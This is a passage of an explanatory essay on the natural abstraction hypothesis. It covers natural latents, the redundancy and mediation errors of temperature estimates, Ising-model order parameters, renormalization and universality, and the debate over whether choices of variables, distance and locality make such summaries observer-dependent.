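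In the earlier example of the line of copyists, the first copy of the coin toss record is wrong 10% of the time. Every combination of record and copy can occur, so only a trivial deterministic constraint holds between them, and there is no exact natural latent. There isn't a good approximate one either. Harwood and Gillen consider two stopgaps that are always available. One is a constant, which leaves all the shared information unexplained, here 0.53 bits. The other is to use one of the two variables as the latent, which mediates perfectly but leaves 0.47 bits that the other variable doesn't reveal. Both errors are large, since the record and its copy share only 0.53 bits.

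Redundancy is easy to achieve when each part nearly determines the other. Harwood, in *Alfred Harwood's Shortform*, proves that any function of the two parts together has redundancy errors no greater than H(X₂ | X₁) and H(X₁ | X₂). If the copy were wrong only once in a million times, you could answer almost any question about the pair from either part alone.

### How well two chunks of gas agree

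Temperature is Wentworth and Lorell's standard example of a natural latent. In a gas at equilibrium, well-separated chunks all have the same temperature, and because of chaos their detailed states are approximately independent given that temperature.

Each molecule has three components of velocity. The kinetic energy in one component averages kT/2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the temperature, and it has a standard deviation of kT/√2. A chunk of N molecules adds up 3N of these, independently, so its total kinetic energy averages 3NkT/2 with a standard deviation of kT√(3N/2). Someone who knew every molecule's speed could therefore work out the temperature with a relative error of about

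√(2/(3N)).

For the 2.5 × 10^19 molecules in a cubic centimetre of air, this is 1.6 × 10^-10, or about 48 billionths of a degree at 20 °C. A cubic micrometre has 25 million molecules, which determine the temperature only to about a twentieth of a degree. These figures assume a gas in perfect equilibrium. No real room is uniform to billionths of a degree, so in practice draughts and warm walls limit the agreement much more than these random fluctuations do.

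Even there, redundancy can't be exact. The true temperature has infinitely many decimal places and neither chunk reveals them all, so the latent has to be a rounded temperature. If you round coarsely, both chunks will almost always give the same value, but you discard information that both chunks contain, so the latent no longer mediates. If you know in advance only that the temperature lies within a one-degree range, two distant cubic centimetres of air share 21.8 bits of information about it, and the errors depend on the rounding as follows.

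| Temperature rounded to the nearest | Redundancy error for each chunk (bits) | Mediation error (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| thousandth of a degree | 0.0001 | 11.8 |
| millionth of a degree | 0.12 | 2.0 |
| 300 billionths of a degree | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| billionth of a degree | 7.6 | almost 0 |

No choice of rounding makes both errors small. The lowest total, counting redundancy once for each chunk, is about 1.5 bits. That is a small share of 21.8 bits, so it's fair to call temperature an approximate natural latent. The coin involves the same tradeoff, since a batch's median is in effect the coin's bias rounded to 0 or 1. This coarse rounding keeps the redundancy error to only 0.058 bits but makes the median a very poor mediator.

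The first row of the table matters most for everyday purposes. If Bob's latent mediates perfectly, he can work out Alice's temperature to the nearest thousandth of a degree with less than 0.0003 bits missing, whatever his latent is. But suppose Bob also keeps only a rounded temperature, and rounds down where Alice rounds to the nearest. His latent doesn't mediate, so the guarantee no longer applies. Each of his values is compatible with two of hers, so he is missing a full bit. Nobody would say Alice and Bob have different concepts of temperature, which suggests that counting missing bits is a stricter standard than people apply to concepts.

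### What the theorems take for granted

The theorems assume that Alice and Bob agree on the full probability distribution over the two parts, which is a strong assumption about two minds. If Alice thinks temperatures near freezing are likely and Bob doesn't, they don't meet it, even if they agree on all the physics. Wentworth and Lorell allow them to disagree about everything else, but the theorems cover only the observations on which their predictions match.

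Alice and Bob must also agree on how to split what they observe into X₁ and X₂. Wentworth and Lorell usually picture parts separated in space or time, but the mathematics doesn't determine the split, and a different one can give a different natural latent or none. A natural latent is choice-relative in this respect, because the probabilities determine it only once someone has chosen the parts.

The argument also requires Bob's latent to explain everything connecting the parts, and many sensible observers don't meet that requirement. Someone who cares only whether to wear a coat can get by with "cold" and "not cold", from which no one could recover the temperature to a tenth of a degree. Wentworth and Lorell offer reasons to expect convergence. A system that must predict one part from the other through a narrow channel will tend to use the smallest mediator, and one that must cope with unreliable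 inputs will tend to track redundant information. But they present these reasons as intuitions and say that convergence was not the paper's main focus.

The theorems apply only if a natural latent exists, and they give no reason to expect one in any particular system. For the gas, equilibrium and chaos provide that reason. For a tree or a bank, someone would have to find two parts that are nearly independent given something that can be inferred from either one alone, and measure how close to independent they are. "Function" has its mathematical meaning here too, so the worry about scrambled codes remains.

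### Stochastic latents and a flawed proof

Wentworth and Lorell's earlier work used a looser kind of redundancy. A stochastic natural latent mediates between the two parts, but its value need not be recoverable from either one. Once you have seen one part, seeing the other must add almost no information about the latent, so I(Λ; X₁ | X₂) and I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) are both close to zero. Wentworth and Lorell call the stricter kind, used in the theorems above, deterministic.

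A reader of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* offered an everyday example. Suppose your mirror fogs up and your skin gets goose pimples below roughly the same temperature. Given the temperature, the mirror and your skin are independent. Once you have seen the mirror, you learn nothing more about the temperature by looking at your skin, but you still don't know the exact temperature. The temperature is therefore a stochastic natural latent. A closely related deterministic natural latent is whether the temperature is above or below the threshold.

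The looser condition gives a weaker guarantee. In a March 2025 version of the paper, Wentworth and Lorell asked only when Alice's latent could be "faithfully expressed" in terms of Bob's, and they later said that this version had an ugly caveat throughout. But stochastic latents are easier to look for in data, because you need only find three variables each of which mediates between the other two. If every stochastic natural latent had a deterministic one nearby, researchers could search for stochastic latents and rely on the guarantees of deterministic ones.

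In the exact case this is true and easy to prove. The possible pairs of values of X₁ and X₂ fall into separate blocks. X₁ and X₂ are independent within each block, and the block's label is a deterministic natural latent. Any stochastic natural latent is that label plus irrelevant noise. Wentworth and Lorell offered a bounty on the approximate case in April 2025 and announced their own proof that August, two weeks before the paper. They believed they had shown that moving to a deterministic latent multiplied the error by at most nine.

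The proof was flawed. One step replaced the latent with a fresh random draw from its distribution given X₂ alone. This makes one redundancy condition hold perfectly, and Wentworth and Lorell thought they had shown that it could worsen the other by only a limited factor. Harwood and Gillen found that the step failed, and with Lorell's help they produced cases in which the error grows without limit. The two theorems on translation were unaffected, since they use the deterministic condition from the start. But Wentworth and Lorell no longer had a proof that this condition was no more restrictive than the old one.

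In *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, they found that the step works if errors are measured with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, another measure of the distance between two probability distributions. They were unsure whether to switch everything over to it, or how to decide which measure of error is right. Harwood and Gillen kept the original measure and searched for counterexamples to the claim itself. With two-valued variables, the best deterministic latent they found had at most about 1.82 times the total error of the best stochastic one. With three-valued variables, the maximum was about 1.79. They nearly proved the claim for the case where both variables are fair coins, but had no promising approach to the general case.

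In August 2026, Lorell published a general proof that the best deterministic latent has at most 1,771 times the total error of any stochastic one. The proof took a month of work with AI models, which wrote it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Someone who had written out the conjecture in Lean independently confirmed that the proof settles that version too. People working on the problem have since cut the factor to 96, and the true factor seems to be around 2.

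The size of the factor matters. For the two chunks of gas, the unrounded temperature is a stochastic natural latent with a total error of one bit. It mediates perfectly, and after you have seen one chunk, the other adds half a bit of information about the temperature. A factor of 2 would guarantee a deterministic latent with an error of at most two bits, and rounding to 300 billionths of a degree gives an error slightly below that. A factor of 96 guarantees only an error of at most 96 bits. But the two chunks share only 21.8 bits, so even a constant, which carries no information about the gas, has a smaller error than that.

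## Phase transitions and order parameters

Two observers who want to share a temperature have to round it, and no rounding makes both errors small. The direction in which most of a magnet's atoms point is a summary without this problem. In the simplest kind of magnet, each atom can point only up or down. Below a certain temperature, most of them point the same way, and you can tell which way from either end of the magnet. Above that temperature, there is no common direction, and looking at one end doesn't help you predict the other.

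Physicists call an abrupt change like this a phase transition. An order parameter is a macrovariable that is zero in one phase and non-zero in the other. For the magnet it is the magnetisation, the average direction of the atoms. For water in a sealed vessel it is the difference in density between the liquid and the steam, which shrinks to zero at 374 °C. Order parameters are the best candidates for macrovariables that no observer chose, because the temperature at which distant parts start to share information and the information they share both depend on how the atoms interact. In one model of a magnet, physicists can calculate both exactly.

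### The Ising model

Wilhelm Lenz proposed the Ising model in 1920 and gave it to his student Ernst Ising. Each site of a grid holds a "spin" that is either +1 (up) or −1 (down). A pair of neighbours has energy −J if they agree and +J if they disagree, and spins further apart don't interact. A configuration with total energy E has a probability proportional to e^(−E/kT), where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At low temperatures, most neighbours therefore agree. At high temperatures, the spins are usually disordered because there are so many more disordered configurations. Reversing every spin leaves the energy unchanged, so a configuration and its reverse are equally probable.

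Lars Onsager solved the two-dimensional square grid in 1944, and C. N. Yang later published the formula for its magnetisation. As *Scale invariance, fractal dynamics, and critical exponents at the phase transition* (2026) sets out, a very large grid has

M = [1 − sinh⁻⁴(2J/kT)]^(1/8)

below the critical temperature and M = 0 at or above it. With temperature in units of J/k, the critical value is 2/ln(1 + √2), or about 2.269. At temperature 2.0, sinh(1) is 1.175 and its fourth power is 1.907, so M = (1 − 0.524)^(1/8) = 0.911. About 96% of the spins then point in the majority direction.

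The other quantity that matters here is the correlation length, ξ, which sets how quickly the influence of one spin on others fades with distance. *Algebra versus analysis in statistical mechanics and quantum field theory* gives the average product of two spins a long distance R apart as approximately

M² + A R^(−p) e^(−R/ξ),

where A depends on the direction from one spin to the other and p is 2 below the critical temperature and 1/2 above it. The second term dies away with distance, but M² doesn't. Along a row of the grid, with K = J/kT, the exact results are 1/ξ = 4K − 2 ln coth K in the cold phase and 1/ξ = ln coth K − 2K in the hot one.

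| Temperature | Magnetisation | Correlation length (sites) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.987 | 0.6 |
| 2.0 | 0.911 | 2.2 |
| 2.26 | 0.613 | 70 |
| 2.5 | 0 | 6.0 |
| 3.0 | 0 | 2.1 |

### One bit at any distance

At temperature 2.0, two spins a million sites apart agree 91.5% of the time, because each usually points in the majority direction. If the majority direction is equally likely to be up or down, the two spins share 0.58 bits of information. Two large blocks of spins share almost exactly one bit, because you can determine the majority direction from either block with near certainty.

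At temperature 3.0, only the fading term remains. Fifty sites is more than 23 correlation lengths, so two spins that far apart have a correlation of around 10^-11 and share less than 10^-22 bits. Two blocks that far apart, with a few thousand spins each, contain millions of such pairs but still share far less than a billionth of a bit.

The direction bit passes both tests for a natural latent, redundancy and mediation. It is redundant because a 100 by 100 block of spins at temperature 2.0 would indicate the wrong direction only if an island of opposite spins covered half of it. The island's boundary would be at least 250 sites long, and each boundary site multiplies the island's probability by about 0.8, so the chance is roughly 10^-25. The bit satisfies mediation because knowing the direction accounts for the M² term, and the remaining covariance between two spins 50 sites apart is below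 10^-13.

Both errors are negligible here, unlike those for the gas, because the direction has only two possible values and so needs no rounding. This assumes everyone already knows the temperature. If they don't, the blocks also share information about the temperature, and the rounding problem returns for that part of the summary.

The bit also depends on what the observers knew beforehand. If someone cooled the magnet in a weak upward field, everyone could predict the direction, and distant blocks would share no further information. *Mutual information and spontaneous symmetry breaking* (2015) proves a similar result for a class of quantum magnets. Throughout the ordered phase, the information shared over long distances is exactly zero in states fully settled on one direction and positive in states that combine both directions.

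The information two blocks share also depends on the distance between them. Wilms, Troyer and Verstraete (2010), in *Mutual information in classical spin models*, calculated the information shared by two adjoining halves of a long Ising cylinder, 32 or 64 sites around. It is exactly one bit at absolute zero and tends to zero at high temperatures, but it peaks above the critical temperature, where there is no magnetisation. Halves that touch share a lot of detail along their border, and this detail can outweigh the single bit from the order parameter. Isolating the order parameter requires a gap of many correlation lengths between the blocks.

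### Renormalization

Renormalization explains why the rest of the detail disappears. Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, divide each round of it into a coarse-graining and a rescaling. For a magnet, the procedure goes as follows:

1. Divide the grid into blocks, say two sites by two, and replace each block with one new spin based on the average of the old ones.
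2. Shrink the new grid so that neighbouring blocks are one site apart, and work out what couplings between the new spins would reproduce their statistics.
3. Repeat, and see which couplings grow and which fade.

Physicists call the couplings that grow relevant and those that fade irrelevant.

The arithmetic is simplest for a one-dimensional chain of spins, where you can remove every second spin instead of averaging. The remaining spins have a new coupling K′, given by tanh K′ = (tanh K)². The line of copyists follows the same rule, because the correlations between neighbours multiply. If K starts at 1, repeated removal takes tanh K from 0.76 to 0.58, 0.34, 0.11 and 0.01. The coupling always shrinks towards zero, so a long chain has no magnetisation at any temperature above absolute zero, as Ising found.

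In two dimensions, the two quantities that grow with block size are the distance from the critical temperature and any external magnetic field. Shrock (2022), in *On General-n Coefficients in Series Expansions for Row Spin-Spin Correlation Functions*, gives their exponents as 1 and 15/8. Each time the block size doubles, the distance from the critical temperature grows by a factor of 2 and the field by a factor of 2^(15/8), about 3.7. An extra interaction between diagonal neighbours shifts the critical temperature, but its other effects fade.

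These two exponents determine how the magnetisation vanishes. Suppose a magnet is 0.1% below its critical temperature. After ten doublings, the distance from the critical temperature is about a thousand times larger, and the blocks look like an ordinary cold magnet with a magnetisation near one. Each doubling raises the magnetisation by a factor of 2^(2 − 15/8) = 2^(1/8), so the original magnetisation must be about 2^(−10/8) times a number near one. In general, the magnetisation is proportional to the distance below the critical temperature raised to the power

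β = (d − y_h)/y_t,

where d is the number of dimensions, y_h is the field's exponent and y_t is the temperature's. Here β is 1/8. If that is right, getting a thousand times closer to the critical temperature should divide the magnetisation by 1000^(1/8), or 2.37. Yang's formula gives 0.515 at a thousandth below the critical temperature and 0.217 at a millionth below, which is that ratio.

### Why fluids and magnets share exponents

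Because other details fade, many different systems have the same exponents, which physicists call universality. *A brief account of the Ising and Ising-like models* (2015) notes that β is 1/8 on any two-dimensional lattice. According to Shrock, the exponents also stay the same if you allow spins with more than two values, make the vertical coupling differ from the horizontal one, or add interactions between more distant spins. This holds as long as reversing every spin leaves the energy unchanged and the spins can still satisfy all the interactions at once. These changes alter the exact correlations between particular spins, so only the large-scale behaviour is universal.

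A fluid can belong to the same class as a magnet. Divide the fluid into small cells and label each one +1 if it contains a molecule and −1 if it is empty. The cells are then mostly +1 in a liquid and mostly −1 in a gas, like the up and down spins in a magnet. Full and empty cells aren't exactly symmetric in real fluids, but near the critical point this asymmetry doesn't change the exponents. According to Quanta Magazine, physicists in the 1960s wondered how such an unrealistic picture could get such specific numbers right. Kenneth Wilson explained this in 1971 and won a Nobel Prize for it.

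In three dimensions there is no exact solution, but the best calculations give exponents of about 1.587 for temperature and 2.482 for the field, so β is (3 − 2.482)/1.587, or about 0.326. In 1945 E. A. Guggenheim plotted the densities of eight simple fluids, including neon, nitrogen and methane, on a single curve and found an exponent of about 1/3. In 1962 Peter Heller and George Benedek measured 0.335 in manganese fluoride, a magnetic crystal. In 1976 Robert Hocken and Michael Moldover measured xenon, sulphur hexafluoride and carbon dioxide much closer to their critical points, and reported values of about 0.32 to 0.33.

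The number of dimensions and the symmetry still matter. In potassium cobalt fluoride, where the magnetic atoms lie in well-separated layers, the measured exponent β is about 0.12, close to the two-dimensional value of 1/8. Magnets whose atoms can point in any direction in space have a β of about 0.37. But the density of xenon and the magnetism of manganese fluoride have nearly the same exponent, and someone could measure it in xenon without knowing anything about molecules.

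### How many parameters stay visible

*Invariance before structure* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of compression. In natural abstraction, a coarse summary of a system's state, such as the direction bit, is enough to predict what matters. In universality, large-scale behaviour depends on only a few combinations of a model's microscopic parameters, such as coupling strengths.

In *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models* (2013), Machta, Chachra and colleagues measured the second kind using Fisher information, which measures how much a small change in a parameter alters the probabilities of what you observe. If one combination of parameters has 10^10 times less Fisher information than another, you need about 10^10 times as much data to measure it equally well.

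Their first example is a particle that hops along a line. Seven parameters give the probabilities that it stays put or moves up to three sites either way. If you observe many particles after one hop, you can measure all seven parameters equally well. After many hops, the particles' distribution mostly reflects whether their total number is changing, how fast they drift and how fast they spread out. When there is no drift and the measurement error at each site is fixed, the information about these and other features changes with time t as follows.

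| Feature of the distribution | Information grows or shrinks as | Change when t rises a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
| Total number of particles | t^(3/2) | 1,000 times more |
| Drift | t^(1/2) | 10 times more |
| Rate of spreading | t^(−1/2) | 10 times less |
| Lopsidedness | t^(−3/2) | 1,000 times less |
| Next correction to the shape | t^(−5/2) | 100,000 times less |

The rate of spreading also gets harder to measure, but it always remains easier to measure than the finer features. This is why the standard equation for diffusion needs only the first three rows. Machta and colleagues remark that you can't infer the bond angle of a water molecule from a diffusion measurement, and wouldn't need the angle to understand the measurement.

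Their second example is an Ising model at its critical point, on a 64 by 64 grid, with 13 parameters: one for the magnetic field and 12 for couplings between nearby spins. They coarse-grained by looking only at alternate sites, like the black squares of a chessboard, then at alternate sites among those, and so on. Two combinations of parameters, the field and the distance from the critical temperature, stayed almost as easy to measure as before. The others became harder to measure with each step.

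The compression appeared only after coarse-graining. Machta and colleagues acknowledge that the ordinary two-parameter Ising model describes a ferromagnet or a mixture of liquids poorly when every spin is visible. They found a similar hierarchy of parameters in models from systems biology and other fields, but they note that many sciences have no clear gap between the scales of the details and the observations. Renormalization can't explain the hierarchy in those cases, at least not in the same way.

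### Finite magnets

Yang's formula describes an infinite grid. On a finite grid, every average is a ratio of finite sums of smooth functions of temperature, so none can change abruptly. Real magnets are finite, so strictly speaking none has a phase transition. Without a field, a finite magnet's average magnetisation is exactly zero at every temperature, because the magnet eventually reverses and spends as long pointing down as up.

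Philosophers of physics disagree about how much the infinite limit matters. Robert Batterman argued in *Critical Phenomena and Breaking Drops* (2005) that it is essential to explaining universality. Jeremy Butterfield replied in *Less is Different* (2011) that a weaker but still striking version of the new behaviour appears in large finite systems.

For natural latents, Butterfield's version is enough. A 100 by 100 Ising grid at temperature 2.0, with its opposite edges joined, must grow a band of opposite spins with two boundaries, each 100 sites long, before it can reverse its magnetization. It therefore reverses only roughly once in 10^20 rounds of updating, where each round gives every spin one chance to flip. A 10 by 10 grid reverses after something like a hundred rounds. In a magnet one centimetre across, the transition is spread over a temperature range only about a trillionth of the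 critical temperature.

In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples of a natural latent, one component of the state almost certainly stays the same over some period while the rest gets thoroughly mixed. That component is an approximate natural latent between the states at the start and end of the period. For the 100 by 100 grid, the direction qualifies over any period long enough to scramble the individual spins and much shorter than 10^20 rounds. Batterman's point still limits this claim, because a direction that lasts for 10^20 rounds is not an exact deterministic constraint.

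### Topological phases

Some phases have no local order parameter. In topological phases, such as the electron fluids of the fractional quantum Hall effect, no measurement on a small patch reveals the kind of order present. Franz Wegner introduced classical models with a similar property in 1971.

A simple version uses a square grid drawn on the surface of a doughnut. Each edge is labeled +1 or −1 so that the four numbers around every square multiply to +1, and all such labelings are equally likely. The numbers along a closed loop that goes once around the doughnut have the same product as those along any parallel loop, because the two loops differ only by the squares between them, and each square contributes +1. The whole grid therefore stores one bit for loops in that direction.

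A patch that doesn't go all the way around the doughnut gives no information about this bit, and two separate patches share no information. But if the two parts are bands that each circle the doughnut in the direction of the loops, either band alone reveals the bit, and the bands are independent once you know it. The bit is therefore an exact natural latent over bands, while two patches have only a trivial one. Someone who looked for abstractions by comparing compact regions of space, as one would in a gas or a magnet, would miss the bit.

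### Glasses

When a liquid cools into a glass, it becomes rigid without its atoms forming a regular pattern. A snapshot of the atoms in a glass looks much like a snapshot of the liquid. Physicists still dispute whether a true phase transition underlies the change, and they have no agreed order parameter for it. Machine learning has produced at least one useful local variable, softness, which *Certifying Learned Variables* (2026) describes as predicting where a glass-forming liquid will rearrange.

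Physicists have had more success with spin glasses, which are magnets where the interactions pull each spin in conflicting directions. The spins freeze, but about as many point up as down, so the magnetisation is zero. In 1975 Sam Edwards and Philip Anderson proposed averaging each spin over time, squaring the result, and then averaging over all the spins. This quantity is positive if the spins are frozen, whatever their pattern. To measure it, you have to compare the material with itself at a later time, not one region with another.

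Glass, like the printed novel, is a problem for the claim that few quantities survive, because a window pane keeps nearly the same arrangement of atoms from day to day. But two distant pieces of the pane share little beyond their composition, temperature and history of cooling. So you need a long summary of a piece of glass to predict that same piece later, but only a short one to predict another piece elsewhere.

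### Does the method assume the answer?

Averaging over blocks works for a magnet in which neighbouring spins tend to align. Manganese fluoride is an antiferromagnet, where neighbouring spins tend to point in opposite directions, so in the cold phase they alternate like the squares of a chessboard. The average over any two by two block is close to zero at every temperature, so the first step of the renormalization recipe erases the order. To calculate the right order parameter, you reverse every second spin before averaging. You need to know or guess the alternating pattern before you choose how to coarse-grain.

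This is a serious objection to treating renormalization as an automatic way of finding abstractions, but a weaker objection to the abstractions themselves. On a square grid, reversing every second spin turns the antiferromagnet into an ordinary magnet with the same probabilities. Two large, distant blocks of the cold antiferromagnet therefore still share the same one bit, namely which of the two chessboard patterns the crystal has. The probabilities determine this shared bit, even if a physicist averages the wrong quantity and finds nothing.

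In *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence*, Rosas (2025) tries to derive macrovariables from symmetries of the dynamics. He proves that if certain rearrangements leave a system's transition probabilities unchanged, then a variable that ignores those rearrangements predicts its own future as well as the full microstate does. He tested the idea on Hopfield networks, in which every artificial neuron influences every other and the network settles into one of several stored patterns. His 20-by-20-neuron networks stored the letters G, J and R in every rotation and reflection. Coarse-grainings based on these symmetries predicted their own state 250 steps later substantially better than random coarse-grainings of the same size.

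For magnetisation, though, Rosas defined his rearrangements as those that leave the magnetisation unchanged, then showed that the dynamics respect them. This confirms that magnetisation is a good variable for the network, but a physicist would have to think of it first. The Ising grid doesn't have this symmetry, because moving a spin gives it new neighbours. A grid with all its up spins in one half and all its down spins in the other has the same magnetisation as a random half-and-half mixture, but the two develop very differently. Even where the symmetries hold, smaller sets of rearrangements give finer variables, all the way down to the full microstate, whose future can also be predicted from their own present values, so symmetry alone doesn't determine which level to use.

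### Which sense of objectivity survives

In each of these cases, the summary depends on a choice. The doughnut's bit appears if the parts are bands but not if they are patches, and the summary of a glass depends on whether the comparison is across time or across space. But in an ordinary magnet away from its critical temperature, the choice hardly matters. Any two large, compact blocks share the same bit if they are many correlation lengths apart, whatever their shapes and however wide the gap. Greenspan and colleagues make a similar point about renormalization. It requires someone to choose a notion of scale, but in physical systems many different choices lead to the same large-scale theory. Someone does have to decide to compare distant regions of space, but no observer has to pick magnetisation in particular.

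Whether observers converge on the same order parameter depends on the observers as well as the magnet. An observer who wants to predict a distant block of a cold magnet can't do better than the single bit that records the direction of magnetisation, but one who cares about the energy of nearby spins has good reason to track something else. Weinmann and Klopotek (2026), in *Interpreting learning dynamics of autoencoders*, found that magnetisation dominated what neural networks learned from Ising configurations under some settings, and energy dominated under others.

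## Choices of variable, distance and question behind a summary

Anyone who finds that two distant blocks of a cold magnet share one bit has chosen to describe the magnet spin by spin, to put the blocks many correlation lengths apart, and to ask about the far block as a whole. Critics of the natural abstraction hypothesis have questioned all three choices. If different choices give different summaries, and there is no physical reason to prefer one choice over another, the summary depends on the observer.

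### Two particles, two descriptions

Chan, Lang and Jenner showed that a simple change of coordinates can make redundant information disappear. In their example, two particles on a line are always on the same side of the origin. Suppose their positions, x₁ and x₂, have four equally likely pairs of values. You can also describe the particles by their centre of mass, C = (x₁ + x₂)/2, and their separation, D = x₁ − x₂.

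| x₁ | x₂ | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | −2 |
| −2 | −4 | −3 | 2 |
| −4 | −2 | −3 | −2 |

If you know x₁, you know x₂, so the positions share log₂ 4 = 2 bits. C and D share no information, because D is equally likely to be 2 or −2 whatever the value of C. You can work out either pair of numbers from the other, so neither description leaves anything out. However, the whole state is a natural latent over the two positions, while only a constant is a natural latent over C and D.

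The result holds even if x₁ doesn't determine x₂ exactly. Suppose both particles sit near +10 mm or both near −10 mm, each with an independent, normally distributed error of about 1 mm. The positions then share almost exactly one bit, which is the side they are on, while C and D still share none.

A change of coordinates can also create redundancy. If you toss two coins in different towns, score each +1 or −1, and write down the sum and the difference, exactly one of them will be zero. The sum and difference therefore share one bit, although the coins share no information. *Overview of John’s writing on natural abstractions* gives an even simpler example, in which listing every variable twice makes all the information in the system redundant.

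### Does locality pick the variables?

Wentworth replied that the local structure of the universe gives a strongly preferred way to divide it up. He thinks it makes no sense to use variables that mix the states of five patches of space that are far apart, and an agent's senses don't mix them either. You can still choose how to describe each patch, but measuring x₁ in inches, or recording its cube, doesn't change the information it shares with x₂.

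One of the three reviewers was not convinced. He thought it was reasonable to describe a large number of particles by their centre of mass and their distances from it, and physicists often do so. They also describe a guitar string by the strength of each harmonic, although every harmonic involves the whole string.

This shows that physicists use non-local variables freely, but Wentworth can accept that, because he needs only the parts he compares to be local. His favourite summary, the total energy of a gas, is itself non-local. The two positions are local because an instrument beside the first particle can measure x₁ without going near the second, whereas measuring C or D requires information from both places.

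The reviewer's other objection is harder to answer. Many local changes of variable in overlapping neighbourhoods can add up to a change that involves the whole system. In the cold magnet, for example, you can replace the spins with a record of whether each pair of neighbours agrees, plus the direction of one corner spin. This loses no information, because you can work out any other spin by starting at the corner and following the agreements. Each new variable involves at most two adjacent sites, and without an external field, the magnet's energy depends only on the agreements. Yet two distant blocks of agreements share almost no information. Every large block of spins reveals the direction of magnetisation, but in the new description, only the block with the corner spin does.

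The magnet's interactions with other things can settle which description is right, but its internal interactions can't, because they are local in both. A compass needle near one end responds to the direction of the spins there, and the nearby agreements wouldn't let you predict which way it would swing. Jordan Cotler, Geoffrey Penington and Daniel Ranard gave a more general reason for optimism in *Locality from the Spectrum* (2017), arguing that if a quantum system's energy levels allow a description with local interactions, they almost always allow only one. The exceptions, called dualities, include a swap much like the one between spins and agreements.

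### Records in the quantum wavefunction

Physicists who study measurement have a similar problem. When someone measures a quantum system, the wavefunction (the full quantum description of the system and its surroundings) develops a separate component for each possible outcome. Physicists call these components branches but have no agreed definition of them. In *Classical Branch Structure from Spatial Redundancy in a Many-Body Wavefunction*, Riedel (2016) looked for a definition that didn't assume a preferred observer, measuring device or set of measurable quantities. He assumed only that the system divides into small sites in space, and searched for quantities recorded in several separate regions, so that measurements in any of them give the same answer.

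Redundant records are not enough to pick out a single set of branches. Two entangled particles can each carry a record of whether a spin is up or down and also of whether it points left or right, although no branch can have definite values for both. Adding records doesn't help, because certain error-correcting codes contain two incompatible quantities with any number of records of each. But in those codes, every record of one quantity overlaps every record of the other, so the records must be long and delicate.

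Riedel proved that quantities are compatible if no two records of one quantity together overlap all the records of another. We can guarantee this by choosing a length and requiring every quantity to have at least three records, each of which fits in a sphere of that radius and lies at least that far from the others.

Riedel has noted the resemblance to Wentworth's problem. His result supports Wentworth, since locality is most of what is needed to pick out a single set of branches. But the result also requires a length, and Riedel could not say where that length comes from. If you know only the shapes of the regions that hold the records, incompatible records could always exist at a much larger or smaller scale. *Emergence of outcomes in quantum mechanics* (2019) comments that locality seems fundamental to his method, and that it isn't clear whether the length can be removed. Its preferred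 approach is to look for states that stay predictable, which yields redundant records without assuming locality at the start.

### From the next room to another galaxy

Wentworth's theory also requires a choice of distance. Chan, Lang and Jenner pointed out that a gear's rotation speed matters a few feet away but not in another galaxy or at the heat death of the universe. They asked whether there are distinct levels of abstraction between these extremes or a continuous range.

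*Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions* suggests looking for plateaus, ranges of distance over which the surviving information barely changes. The earlier example of a line of copyists shows when to expect them. Suppose a source holds 111 bits. In the first case, copyists get each of 100 bits wrong one time in ten, each of another ten bits wrong one time in a million, and the last bit never. In the second case, the error rates of the 111 bits are spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, from one in ten to one in ten million.

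| Copies made | Bits left, three kinds of bit | Bits left, evenly spread error rates |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11.8 | 92 |
| 100 | 11.0 | 73 |
| 1,000 | 10.9 | 55 |
| 10,000 | 10.2 | 37 |
| 100,000 | 6.6 | 19 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.1 | 4.7 |
| 10,000,000 | 1.0 | 0.03 |

In the first case, it hardly matters what you mean by "far away". The same 11 bits contain nearly all the information after 100 copies or 1,000. In the second case, each tenfold increase in distance removes about 18 more bits until few are left, so any cutoff for "far away" is arbitrary.

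Natural levels therefore exist where there is a wide gap between the lifetimes of fragile and sturdy details. In a closed room, for example, collisions change an air molecule's velocity in less than a billionth of a second, but a draught can last for many seconds. A two-dimensional Ising magnet at its critical temperature has no gap. Doubling the distance between two spins reduces their correlation by about 16%, whether the original distance is ten sites or ten thousand.

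Spin glasses pose a similar problem with timescale. Shalizi and Moore, in *What Is a Macrostate?*, report that these materials respond distinctly to magnetic fields over sixteen orders of magnitude in frequency. Energy barriers of many heights separate the arrangements the spins can settle into. Over any given period, the spins have almost no chance of crossing the highest barriers, so a description of that period can leave out the arrangements beyond them. A description of a longer period has to include some of those arrangements.

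Defining abstractions by redundancy still requires choosing a distance. Adjacent parts of most systems share a lot of uninteresting detail, so someone has to decide how widely information must be repeated before it counts as part of an abstraction, and nobody has a principled way to choose that threshold.

### Mixtures

Even if everyone agrees on a distance, and exactly two quantities survive at that distance, observers can describe them with different variables. For example, the gear's rotation speed ω and temperature T contain exactly the same information as ωT and ω/T, so the theorems about natural latents give no reason to prefer either pair.

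A single quantity that combines several variables is usually a poor substitute for the variables themselves. A gear that turns 10 times a second at 300 kelvin has the same product of rotation speed and temperature, ωT, as one that turns 12 times a second at 250 kelvin. But the two would drive the next gear at different speeds, and only the second would freeze a drop of water.

Comparing the gear with different neighbours can separate ω from T. The next gear in the train turns at a speed that depends on ω, but it may have a different temperature, so from that gear alone you could work out ω but not ωT. A metal bracket that holds the first gear's axle will be about as warm as the gear but doesn't turn, so from the bracket you could work out T but not ω. This is a better answer than appealing to what people find simple, but it works only if ω and T are transmitted by different routes.

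Interventions can also separate them, since a motor changes a gear's speed and a heater changes its temperature, but no ordinary tool changes ωT without changing ω/T. Li (2026) makes intervention the general test in *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics*, a speculative paper about intelligence. He treats the choice of coordinates as a mere convention and holds that two observations mean the same thing if a limited agent can't tell them apart by their causal behaviour.

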